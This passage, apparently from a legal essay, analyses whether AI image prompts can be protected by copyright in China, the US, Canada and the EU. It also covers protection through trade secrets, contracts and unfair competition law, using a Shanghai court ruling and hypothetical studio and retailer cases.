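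The claim that this ruling was the first of its kind is a little too strong because of the Zhangjiagang ruling, although the Huangpu judges gave the question far more attention. The hope for fewer disputes also seems optimistic. A company whose prompt is a short list of keywords now has good reason not to sue, but the judgment gives little guidance to anyone whose prompt is two pages of careful prose.

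The selection shows that the High People's Court approved of the result. It is weaker evidence that the court endorsed each reason, such as the narrative requirement or the test of lines and colours, because the court heard no appeal and no party argued those points before it. The Beijing Internet Court has also published *Li v. Liu* as one of its own typical cases. A lawyer in a third city could therefore cite one typical case in which a list of phrases counted as creative input and another in which a similar list counted as only an idea.

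Shanghai's judges seem to want to build rules from such cases. In October 2026 the city's High People's Court held a seminar on AI and intellectual property, where it called for extracting rules from typical cases, according to People's Court Daily's *上海：以法治引领人工智能产业创新发展* (2026). More than 50 people attended, including senior judges from Beijing and Guangdong. The three topics were training data, infringement by outputs and platform liability. Copyright in prompts was not among them, which suggests that the court does not consider it urgent.

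### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on AI disputes, 24 articles that it described as the first rules on deciding AI cases from any country's highest court. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, calls them a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law and creates no new law. A judge can use the Opinions to explain a decision but must base the decision on a statute or a formal interpretation. Lower courts will still take them seriously, and certainly more so than a district court's judgment.

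Article 12 covers outputs that infringe copyright. Courts must consider the type of AI service, industry practices, the source of the training data, each party's part in producing the output, any precautions taken and any profit made. They then divide liability among the developer, the provider and the user.

China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, explained the article at the press conference. Li said that nobody escapes liability just because a machine generated the content, and that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care.

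The article also divides the burden of proof. A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must first show that the defendant's AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model operates. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said this duty of disclosure was the biggest breakthrough in the Opinions because it lets courts see inside the AI "black box".

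None of this would have helped the Shanghai company. The rule for users, which the judge applied in the Tianjin comic drama case, applies only if there is an earlier work, and the Huangpu judges had found that the prompts were not works. The duty of disclosure falls on developers, so it would not have helped the company identify the person behind UNI2T. If the company had claimed copyright in its pictures instead, a court would first have had to decide whether they were works, and the Opinions contain no rule on that.

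The omission was deliberate. The commentary that court officials published with the Opinions lists three requirements for a work: human creation, originality and some form of expression. The officials say that scholars and judges disagree strongly about whether AI-generated content can meet these requirements, as 安 reports. They also say that no country has yet set a rule on the question. That is not quite right, because the United Kingdom provided for copyright in computer-generated works with no human author in 1988, and Italy's 2025 amendment covers works that people make with AI tools. The disagreement among China's own courts was a better reason for the omission.

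The drafters told the court's judicial committee that they would handle the open questions through reference cases and answers on an internal platform where judges submit legal questions, and write a rule once they had more experience. The committee approved this plan, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026). Under Article 22, courts are also to make full use of the national case database. A prompt case there would count for more than the Shanghai selection does, so the database is worth watching.

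### Prompts in the 2026 documents

The Opinions discuss prompts as a means of causing harm. Under Article 7, a user who maliciously enters "infringing prompts" to make an AI system generate unlawful content is liable for the damage. If the victim notifies the provider, the provider must take measures such as blocking the instructions, or it may become liable too. The article has no bearing on whether a prompt's author has copyright, because even a completely unoriginal prompt can infringe somebody's rights in this way.

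The court's summary of the part on intellectual property lists liability for infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts and the use of data, but not copyright in prompts. Zhou Jiahai, one of the officials behind the commentary, did mention prompts when explaining why providers cannot check every output in advance. *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026) reports Zhou as saying that an output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt. This remark is weak support for a user's claim to copyright in a picture, because Zhou was explaining why providers have limited control, and a user can influence a picture without being its author.

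The reasons for caution about AI outputs mostly do not apply to prompts. When a person has written a prompt unaided, a court does not have to ask whether a machine wrote it. The court must still decide whether the prompt is original and whether it is expression or only an idea, but courts have long decided both questions for other texts. A judge can therefore rule on a claim to a prompt before the Supreme People's Court settles the status of outputs.

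The same court had issued a formal interpretation on civil copyright disputes on 20 August 2026, which People's Daily Online's *以完善著作权裁判规则助推文化繁荣* (2026) describes as now in force. The interpretation ranks above the Opinions and came nine months after the Huangpu judgment. A lawyer relying on the Huangpu judges' account of originality should first check it against the interpretation. The interpretation evidently did not settle the status of outputs, since the court's officials described the question as open 18 days later.

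### The United States

Copyright is territorial. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, each member country gives foreign authors the same protection it gives its own. If somebody copied the six prompts in Chicago or Toronto, a local court would apply its own country's test for copyright protection, regardless of the Huangpu court's decision.

In the United States the test comes from *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory. Feist had copied more than a thousand of Rural's listings, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. This made the copying easy to prove, but Rural still lost. The Supreme Court held that a work must be independently created and show a minimal degree of creativity. It found no creativity in an alphabetical list of subscribers, regardless of the effort spent collecting the names.

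The American standard for originality is low, and it does not emphasise personal expression as the Chinese judges did, as Barry Sookman points out. Choosing Mucha, papyrus and a naturalist's notes for a turquoise butterfly involves more creativity than putting names in alphabetical order. But American regulations exclude short phrases and "mere listing of ingredients or contents", which describes the company's prompts well. An American court might protect the selection of phrases against word-for-word copying, but it seems more likely to treat the prompts as a list of contents and refuse protection. The company would still have had a better chance than it had in Shanghai.

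The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in its March 2023 registration guidance that some prompts may be creative enough for copyright, but that this would not give the user copyright in what the AI generates from them. The Office's opinion matters because American claimants generally have to apply for registration before they can sue.

In its January 2025 report, the Office took the same view of outputs. It found that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Its example was a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was a string of phrases much like the Shanghai company's, but longer. The picture included most of what the prompt described, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

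On this view, revising the prompt does not make the user the author of the output. The Office compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again, because the user keeps choosing among results that the system determines. It would therefore probably have refused to register the portrait in *Li v. Liu*. A user can still claim copyright in a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output, an original arrangement of generated material, or creative changes made afterwards. The day after publishing the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had selected and regenerated one area after another. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the parts.

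Later court decisions have not undermined the US Copyright Office's position. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. But Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author, so the judges did not need to decide how much prompting would make a person an author. Jason Allen's 2024 lawsuit raised that question directly. Allen had entered at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning Midjourney picture, and the Office had refused to register it unless he disclaimed the AI-generated parts.

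Sookman doubts that the Office's categorical view of outputs is right. The report allows that prompts might one day give users sufficient control, so its conclusion depends on how much control current tools provide. For now, the company would have a better argument for its prompts than for its pictures in the United States, while the reverse is true in China on the decisions so far.

### Canada and the European Union

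Canada would probably give the company its best chance. In *CCH v. Law Society* (2004), publishers sued over a law library's photocopying of their reports of court cases. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a work needs skill and judgment to be protected, but does not have to be novel or unique. It defined skill as the use of knowledge or practised ability, and judgment as a choice between possible options. Both must be more than trivial or purely mechanical.

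The company could argue that it knew Mucha's work, knew what Midjourney responds to, and chose its phrases from many alternatives. The Huangpu judges' complaint that the styles and materials were conventional would matter less, because a person can use skill and judgment to choose among familiar things. But in *CCH* the publishers' summaries of the cases were protected, while the judges' own texts with small editorial corrections were not. The lapis lazuli prompt looks like a small correction to the turquoise one, so the company would have a stronger case for the first butterfly prompt it wrote than for the second.

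The argument about grammar would also not apply. Sookman notes that Anglo-Canadian law traditionally treats a literary work simply as the expression of thought in print or writing, a definition from a 1916 English case about mathematics examination papers. The examiners had used standard mathematical knowledge and spent little time on the questions, but the judge still found the papers original. An examination paper is comparable to a prompt because both are a series of instructions that someone else carries out, although writing an examination paper usually takes more thought than choosing between details such as turquoise and lapis lazuli in a prompt.

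The European test is closer to the Chinese one. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, which means the author made free and creative choices and left a personal mark on the result. Sookman thinks European lawyers might well find the Huangpu court's wording familiar.

Under European law, copyright can protect very short texts. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish company had scanned newspaper articles and stored extracts of eleven words, each a search term with five words on either side. The EU's Court of Justice held that even such an extract could be protected if it expressed the journalist's own creation. Single words could not be protected, but an author could show originality by choosing, ordering and combining them. The shortest prompt in the Shanghai case is more than twice as long as those extracts.

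Sequence is again a weak point for the company, and a later European case, *Funke Medien* (2019), would cause it more trouble. The German government had used copyright to try to stop a newspaper group publishing military briefings. The Court of Justice left the final decision to the German courts, but said that copyright does not protect a purely informative document if its content essentially determines its wording. A prompt that simply specifies a subject, a style and a layout has the same problem.

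The rewritten butterfly prompt, with the torn wing and the hurried notes, should pass all three foreign tests. National differences matter most for prompts like the company's, where the author has made some choices but little of them shows in the wording.

### Methods of operation

Even an original prompt may be challenged abroad as a method of operation. The TRIPs Agreement and the WIPO Copyright Treaty exclude such methods from copyright, along with ideas and procedures. The Shanghai defendants argued in general terms that prompts are methods. Sookman identifies two foreign cases that could strengthen the argument.

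The American case is *Lotus v. Borland* (1995). Lotus made the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, which users controlled with 469 menu commands such as "Copy" and "Print". Borland wrote its own program but copied the commands and their arrangement so that customers could switch without learning a new system. A federal appeals court held that Borland was free to do this because the menus were a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder. The Supreme Court split four to four, which left the decision standing but set no national precedent.

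A prompt operates Midjourney in an ordinary sense, but the comparison with the menus is flawed because Lotus's customers had to use Lotus's commands, while Midjourney accepts almost any words. For example, a user chose the words "Complex and delicate butterfly texture". The suffix parameters are more like menu commands, since Midjourney fixes their form and nobody should own the setting for a picture's proportions.

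Prompts are closer to a macro, a sequence of commands that a Lotus customer wrote to automate a task. The court in the Lotus case worried that customers would have to rewrite their macros for each new program if Lotus owned the command words. It protected users' freedom to write in the system's language, but did not decide whether one user could copy another's macro.

The European case, *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), has a similar structure. Customers had written programs in the SAS language, and World Programming built a rival system that could run them. The Court of Justice held that the EU's software directive does not protect a program's functions or its programming language as expression. Sookman cites the case as authority that commands and combinations of commands are also unprotectable, which goes slightly further than the judgment. The court said that such elements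 are not an intellectual creation on their own, but that an author can be original in choosing, ordering and combining them.

Both cases would therefore be more useful against Midjourney, if it ever claimed to own the form of its commands, than against a user who claims copyright in a particular prompt. Not all American courts accept the broad reasoning in *Lotus*. In *Mitel v. Iqtel* (1997), another appeals court held that a method of operation may still contain protected expression. It refused to protect the telephone command codes in dispute, partly because they were arbitrary or followed industry practice. Similar reasoning would be a convincing way to reject the prompts in the Shanghai case without denying copyright to every text that tells a machine what to do.

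The objection is strongest when a rival only runs the prompt. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a case about bookkeeping forms, the US Supreme Court distinguished between publishing an author's explanation of a system and using the system itself. An American judge could apply the same distinction to stop someone from printing a well-written prompt in a collection while letting others enter it into an image generator. Most people who sell prompts, however, want to control their use.

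### Since the Huangpu judgment

The better-known disputes since November 2025 have been about AI outputs, such as the Wuhan drama and the Italian Brainrot characters. In November 2026, 정, a lawyer at a large Korean firm, still described the Huangpu judgment as the first to directly answer whether copyright protects prompts, and cited no later decision on that question. Although the judgment comes from a lower Chinese court, 정 considers it useful in Korea because Korean law also requires creativity and separates ideas from expression.

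Shared principles are a fair reason to read the judgment abroad, but they do not guarantee the same result. A foreign judge can easily adopt the finding that a list of stock terms shows too little of its author. The requirements of grammar, narrative and artistic beauty would be harder to apply abroad, particularly in Canada, and a foreign lawyer citing the case would do well to leave them out.

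## Protecting a prompt without copyright

For most company prompts, 정 recommends relying on trade secrets and contracts instead of copyright. Chinese unfair competition law offers a third option. The published accounts of the Shanghai case mention only copyright claims, so any view of how the company would have fared on other grounds is an inference.

### Trade secrets

Article 10 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law defines a trade secret as commercial information that the public does not know, that has commercial value, and that its owner has taken steps to keep confidential (translation from China IP Law Update, *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, 2025). The definition does not require originality or exclude ideas, so a bare list of keywords can qualify.

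The market regulator's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), the trade secret rules in force since June 2026, explains each condition. Information is public if people in the field generally know it or can easily get it, which includes common industry practice and anything already disclosed in the media. But reorganising or improving public information can produce a secret, so a prompt made entirely of stock phrases could qualify if the combination works well and others could not easily find it. Information can have commercial value just because it shortens development time. Failed experiments can have commercial value too, so a company's notes on wordings that produced bad pictures may also be worth protecting.

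The owner has to take reasonable precautions before anything leaks. The rules list confidentiality agreements, graded access, activity logs, marking, encryption, and requiring departing staff to return or delete the confidential material they hold.

Regulators in Hangzhou have already applied trade secret law to prompts. An algorithm expert named Sun led development of an AI review model for a company there. While still employed, Sun set up a second company in his spouse's name, and in June 2024 he sent its developers the first company's prompt templates, review rules and annotation standards. The Hangzhou regulator fined him 350,000 yuan (about US$49,000) in May 2026. Legal Daily's *市场监管总局公布六起侵犯商业秘密典型案例* (2026) reproduces the official commentary, which calls this China's first trade secret case about a specialised large AI model.

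China IP Law Update's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* reports that prompts can "independently" be trade secrets, which in context means independently of source code. The experts who advised the regulator assessed the prompts, rules and standards together, so the case is weaker support for a claim to a single prompt. The decision also came from a regulator rather than a court, and the fine goes to the government, so an owner who wants compensation has to sue.

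Another case in the same collection is closer to creative work. A production assistant in Chongqing downloaded an unpublished script for a short drama from the company's office system and gave it to another studio, which filmed it without knowing where it came from. The company had limited access to the script and logged downloads. The regulator treated the script as a trade secret and fined the assistant 50,000 yuan. A set of unpublished prompts for an illustrated series could plausibly get the same treatment.

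No Chinese court appears to have ruled on whether a prompt is a trade secret. The closest decision is from a Shenzhen case about a recommendation algorithm, which the Supreme People's Court chose as a typical case in 2025. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026) concludes from this case that an algorithm built on existing models can still be a trade secret. The same reasoning would help the owner of a prompt built from familiar terms.

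In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued Pathway Medical in an American court and accused it of stealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The suit ended shortly after filing, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), so it is evidence that companies value such prompts but not that courts protect them.

### How a secret prompt stops being secret

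A company that treats a prompt as a trade secret still has to send it to an AI system every time it uses it. Unless the company runs the model itself, another business receives the text. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) says that whether this destroys the trade secret depends on the platform's terms, technical set-up and confidentiality controls. It describes early American decisions as strict about public AI tools.

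One of those decisions is *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which Rebecca Trinidad, representing herself, claimed that OpenAI had taken frameworks for AI development that she had created while using ChatGPT. The court dismissed her trade secret claim in January 2026 and did not let her try again, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business group. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls it the first decision to directly address whether sharing a secret with a generative AI platform ends its protection. Her case was unusual because she was suing the platform over material she had typed into it. A company suing a former employee would have a more sympathetic case, but a Chinese judge would probably still ask what the AI provider was allowed to do with the prompts.

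Trade secret law also lets rivals develop the same prompt themselves, or learn what they can by analysing a product they obtained publicly. Former employees may use the general skills they picked up at work. Someone who has become good at writing prompts for furniture photographs can write new ones for a competitor, but cannot take the old employer's files.

A trade secret claim is easier to prove in one respect than the Shanghai company's copyright claim was. The regulator may find an infringement if the defendant's information is substantially the same as the secret and the defendant had an opportunity to get it, unless the defendant shows a lawful source. But regulators across China handled only 383 trade secret cases between the start of 2024 and August 2026, according to *将研究制定关于加强商业秘密保护的意见* (每经网, 2026), so a company with one leaked prompt may not get an investigation.

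The Shanghai company would very probably have failed to show that its prompts were secret. Midjourney displayed them to the public, and regulators judge secrecy as of the time of the alleged infringement. The company might have had a claim if somebody had copied the prompts before they appeared in the gallery, but nothing in the reports suggests this. Even if the company had used private settings, a defendant could have argued that references to Mucha, papyrus and mirror symmetry were common practice in the field. Anyone can now also read the prompts in accounts of the judgment.

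### Contracts

A contract can protect a prompt that is neither original nor secret, because the parties can agree on almost any restriction. A studio might let a client use 20 prompts for one advertising campaign and forbid any other use. If the client breaks the agreement, the studio can claim its losses or a sum set in the contract, although a Chinese court may reduce that sum if it greatly exceeds the actual loss.

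정 advises companies to name prompts in outsourcing contracts both as confidential information and as something the contractor must deliver. Under Chinese law, a contractor who writes a prompt that qualifies for copyright keeps the copyright unless the contract says otherwise. If the prompt counts as a technical secret developed on commission, both sides may be free to use it and pass it on. A contractor paid only for finished pictures could keep the prompts and use them for a competitor.

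*人工智能提示词* (2026), an American article translated on a Chinese government website, also recommends clauses that stop AI vendors from training models on a customer's prompts. A large customer may be able to negotiate one. A small customer will usually have to choose a service whose standard terms already include it. (The article illustrates its case for secrecy with a prompt that turns one blog post into a set of social media posts, and prints the prompt in full.)

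A Chinese employer can require employees to keep prompts confidential, but it generally cannot set a fixed penalty for employees who break that duty, although it can for contractors. It can set one for breach of a non-compete agreement, but such an agreement can last at most two years after the employee leaves, and the employer must pay compensation during that time. The compensation may cost more than a library of picture prompts is worth.

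A contract's main weakness is that it normally binds only the people who made it. If a contractor posts a company's prompts on a forum, the company can sue the contractor but not a stranger who finds them there and has no reason to suspect a leak.

The Shanghai company had no reported contract with Zhu and Sheng. It probably could not have enforced Midjourney's terms against another user, because those terms were an agreement between each user and Midjourney. The terms also allowed remixing.

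### Unfair competition

Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. Under a 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, this general clause applies to conduct that neither the law's specific prohibitions nor the patent, trademark and copyright laws cover, according to Mondaq's *The Chinese Supreme People's Court Released New Interpretation on Several Issues*. That scope makes the clause attractive to a claimant whose prompt is protected neither by copyright nor as a trade secret.

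It is debatable whether an unoriginal prompt falls into that gap. A claimant could argue that the general clause is available because copyright law does not cover the prompt. A defendant would reply that copyright law deliberately leaves ideas and stock phrases free to use, and that a court should not restrict them through the general clause. The defendant has the better argument when the only complaint is copying, because otherwise the general clause would protect nearly everything that fails the originality test.

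The claimant therefore has to show something unfair about how the defendant copied or used the prompt. In an earlier case about kelp exports, the Supreme People's Court defined business ethics as standards that people in the trade generally recognise. Global Law Office (2022) reads the newer interpretation as dropping the need for general recognition, but *China: Judicial Interpretation of Anti-Unfair Competition Law was Released* (Zhu and Chen) still describes a code widely followed and acknowledged in its field. On either reading, a claimant needs evidence of how people in the trade behave, and in 2022 Midjourney users openly reused each other's prompts.

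The more specific rules would not have helped the Shanghai company much either:

- **Confusion.** Article 7 prohibits using another business's influential name, packaging or online name in a way that misleads people about who made a product. Zhu and Sheng put their own names on the art book, and there is no report that buyers associated that style of picture with the company.
- **Data.** Since October 2025, Article 13 has prohibited taking data that another business lawfully holds by improper means such as fraud or getting around technical protections. It could help a shop whose paid prompts somebody took without paying. The Shanghai prompts were on open display, and the defendants had used the pictures before the rule took effect.

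Substantial investment would make an unfair competition claim more persuasive. One of the Supreme People's Court's typical unfair competition cases for 2025 concerns AI model weights, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which can take a great deal of data and computing power, and a rival that copies them avoids that expense. A rival that copied the six prompts saved only a little typing and any testing that went into them.

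정 warns that reusing published prompts could also lead to claims for breach of contract and unfair competition. 정 sees the most risk in using the same prompt to make practically the same picture and selling it in the same market. Zhu and Sheng came close to doing this and won, but a user who reused a more original prompt might lose.

### A studio and a furniture retailer

Suppose a small studio posts each of its pictures with the full prompt, because followers like to see how the pictures were made. Suppose also that a furniture retailer has 300 tested prompts that its staff and ten contractors use to make catalogue pictures.

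| | Studio that publishes its prompts | Retailer with a private library |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Only in drafts, notes and prompts it has not published | Probably in the library as a whole, and perhaps in individual prompts |
| Contract | Against clients and partners who agree to limits | Against staff and contractors, and perhaps the AI provider |
| Unfair competition | If a rival causes confusion or behaves improperly in some other way | Mainly through the trade secret rules |
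| Main cost | Rivals can run its prompts | Administration, suitable AI accounts, slower sharing |

Publishing a prompt brings the studio publicity, but the studio cannot make the prompt secret again. It can still claim copyright in the pictures if it keeps good records of how it generated them. If a few prompts account for most of its income, it could publish the pictures made with them but not the text, or release the prompts only after it has finished selling the series. It would need to use a private setting on the image generator from the first test, since someone may already have copied a prompt that was briefly public.

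The retailer can protect more by following 정's advice, which amounts to classifying the tested prompts as confidential, restricting who can open them, covering them in contracts and checking the AI service's terms. A simpler option would be to give each contractor only the 20 or 30 prompts needed for the current job, which would limit the damage from a leak and make its source easier to find.

If a contractor sells the prompt library to a rival, the retailer can sue the contractor. It can also sue the rival if the rival knew or should have known where the prompts came from, and a suspiciously low price would help prove that. If the contractor posts the library online, the retailer may be left with a claim against only the contractor, who may be unable to pay for the damage.

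The prompts may not be worth this much trouble to the retailer. If a competent newcomer could write equally good ones in a day, keeping them secret has little value. A new version of the image generator may also require different prompts. The test results and notes may stay useful for longer, because they record what customers liked and which mistakes to avoid.

### The trade in prompts

Neither strategy suits someone who sells prompts to strangers. PromptBase, an online marketplace for prompts, reports more than 300,000 users, according to Wu, who argues that this trade needs a clearer legal framework. A prompt is plain text, so a buyer can easily copy it or pass it on. Wu writes that without exclusive protection a prompt is in the public domain once sold, and that its price then falls. This overstates the legal position, because the seller can restrict the buyer by contract and an original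 prompt keeps its copyright. But the practical problem is real, because a seller with a thousand anonymous buyers will struggle to find out which of them leaked a prompt.

Wu proposes that, before any new statute, courts set criteria for protecting prompts through judicial interpretation and marketplaces write standards on the rights of authors, buyers and AI providers. Wu also suggests treating some prompts as joint works of a human and a machine. This would create more problems than it solves, because a machine cannot sign a licence or use its share of the income, and a person who contributed original wording can already claim copyright in it.

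The case for a new exclusive right is weak. Prompt writers do not seem to need the incentive, because many publish their prompts for free and the marketplace grew without such a right. Wu accepts that a prompt's value depends on the model that runs it, so a right lasting for decades would mostly cover obsolete prompts. A right that also covered independently written prompts would restrict ordinary language, as the Huangpu judges feared. A right only against copying would be safer, but just as hard to enforce against anonymous buyers.

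The European Union's experience with databases is a reason for caution about creating a new right for prompts. In 1996 it created a special right for businesses that invest in collecting data, even when the result is not original. A 2005 European Commission review found no proof that the right had increased the production of databases. Marketplace rules are a better place to start for prompts, because a marketplace can close the account of a seller who resells other people's work and can change rules that work badly.
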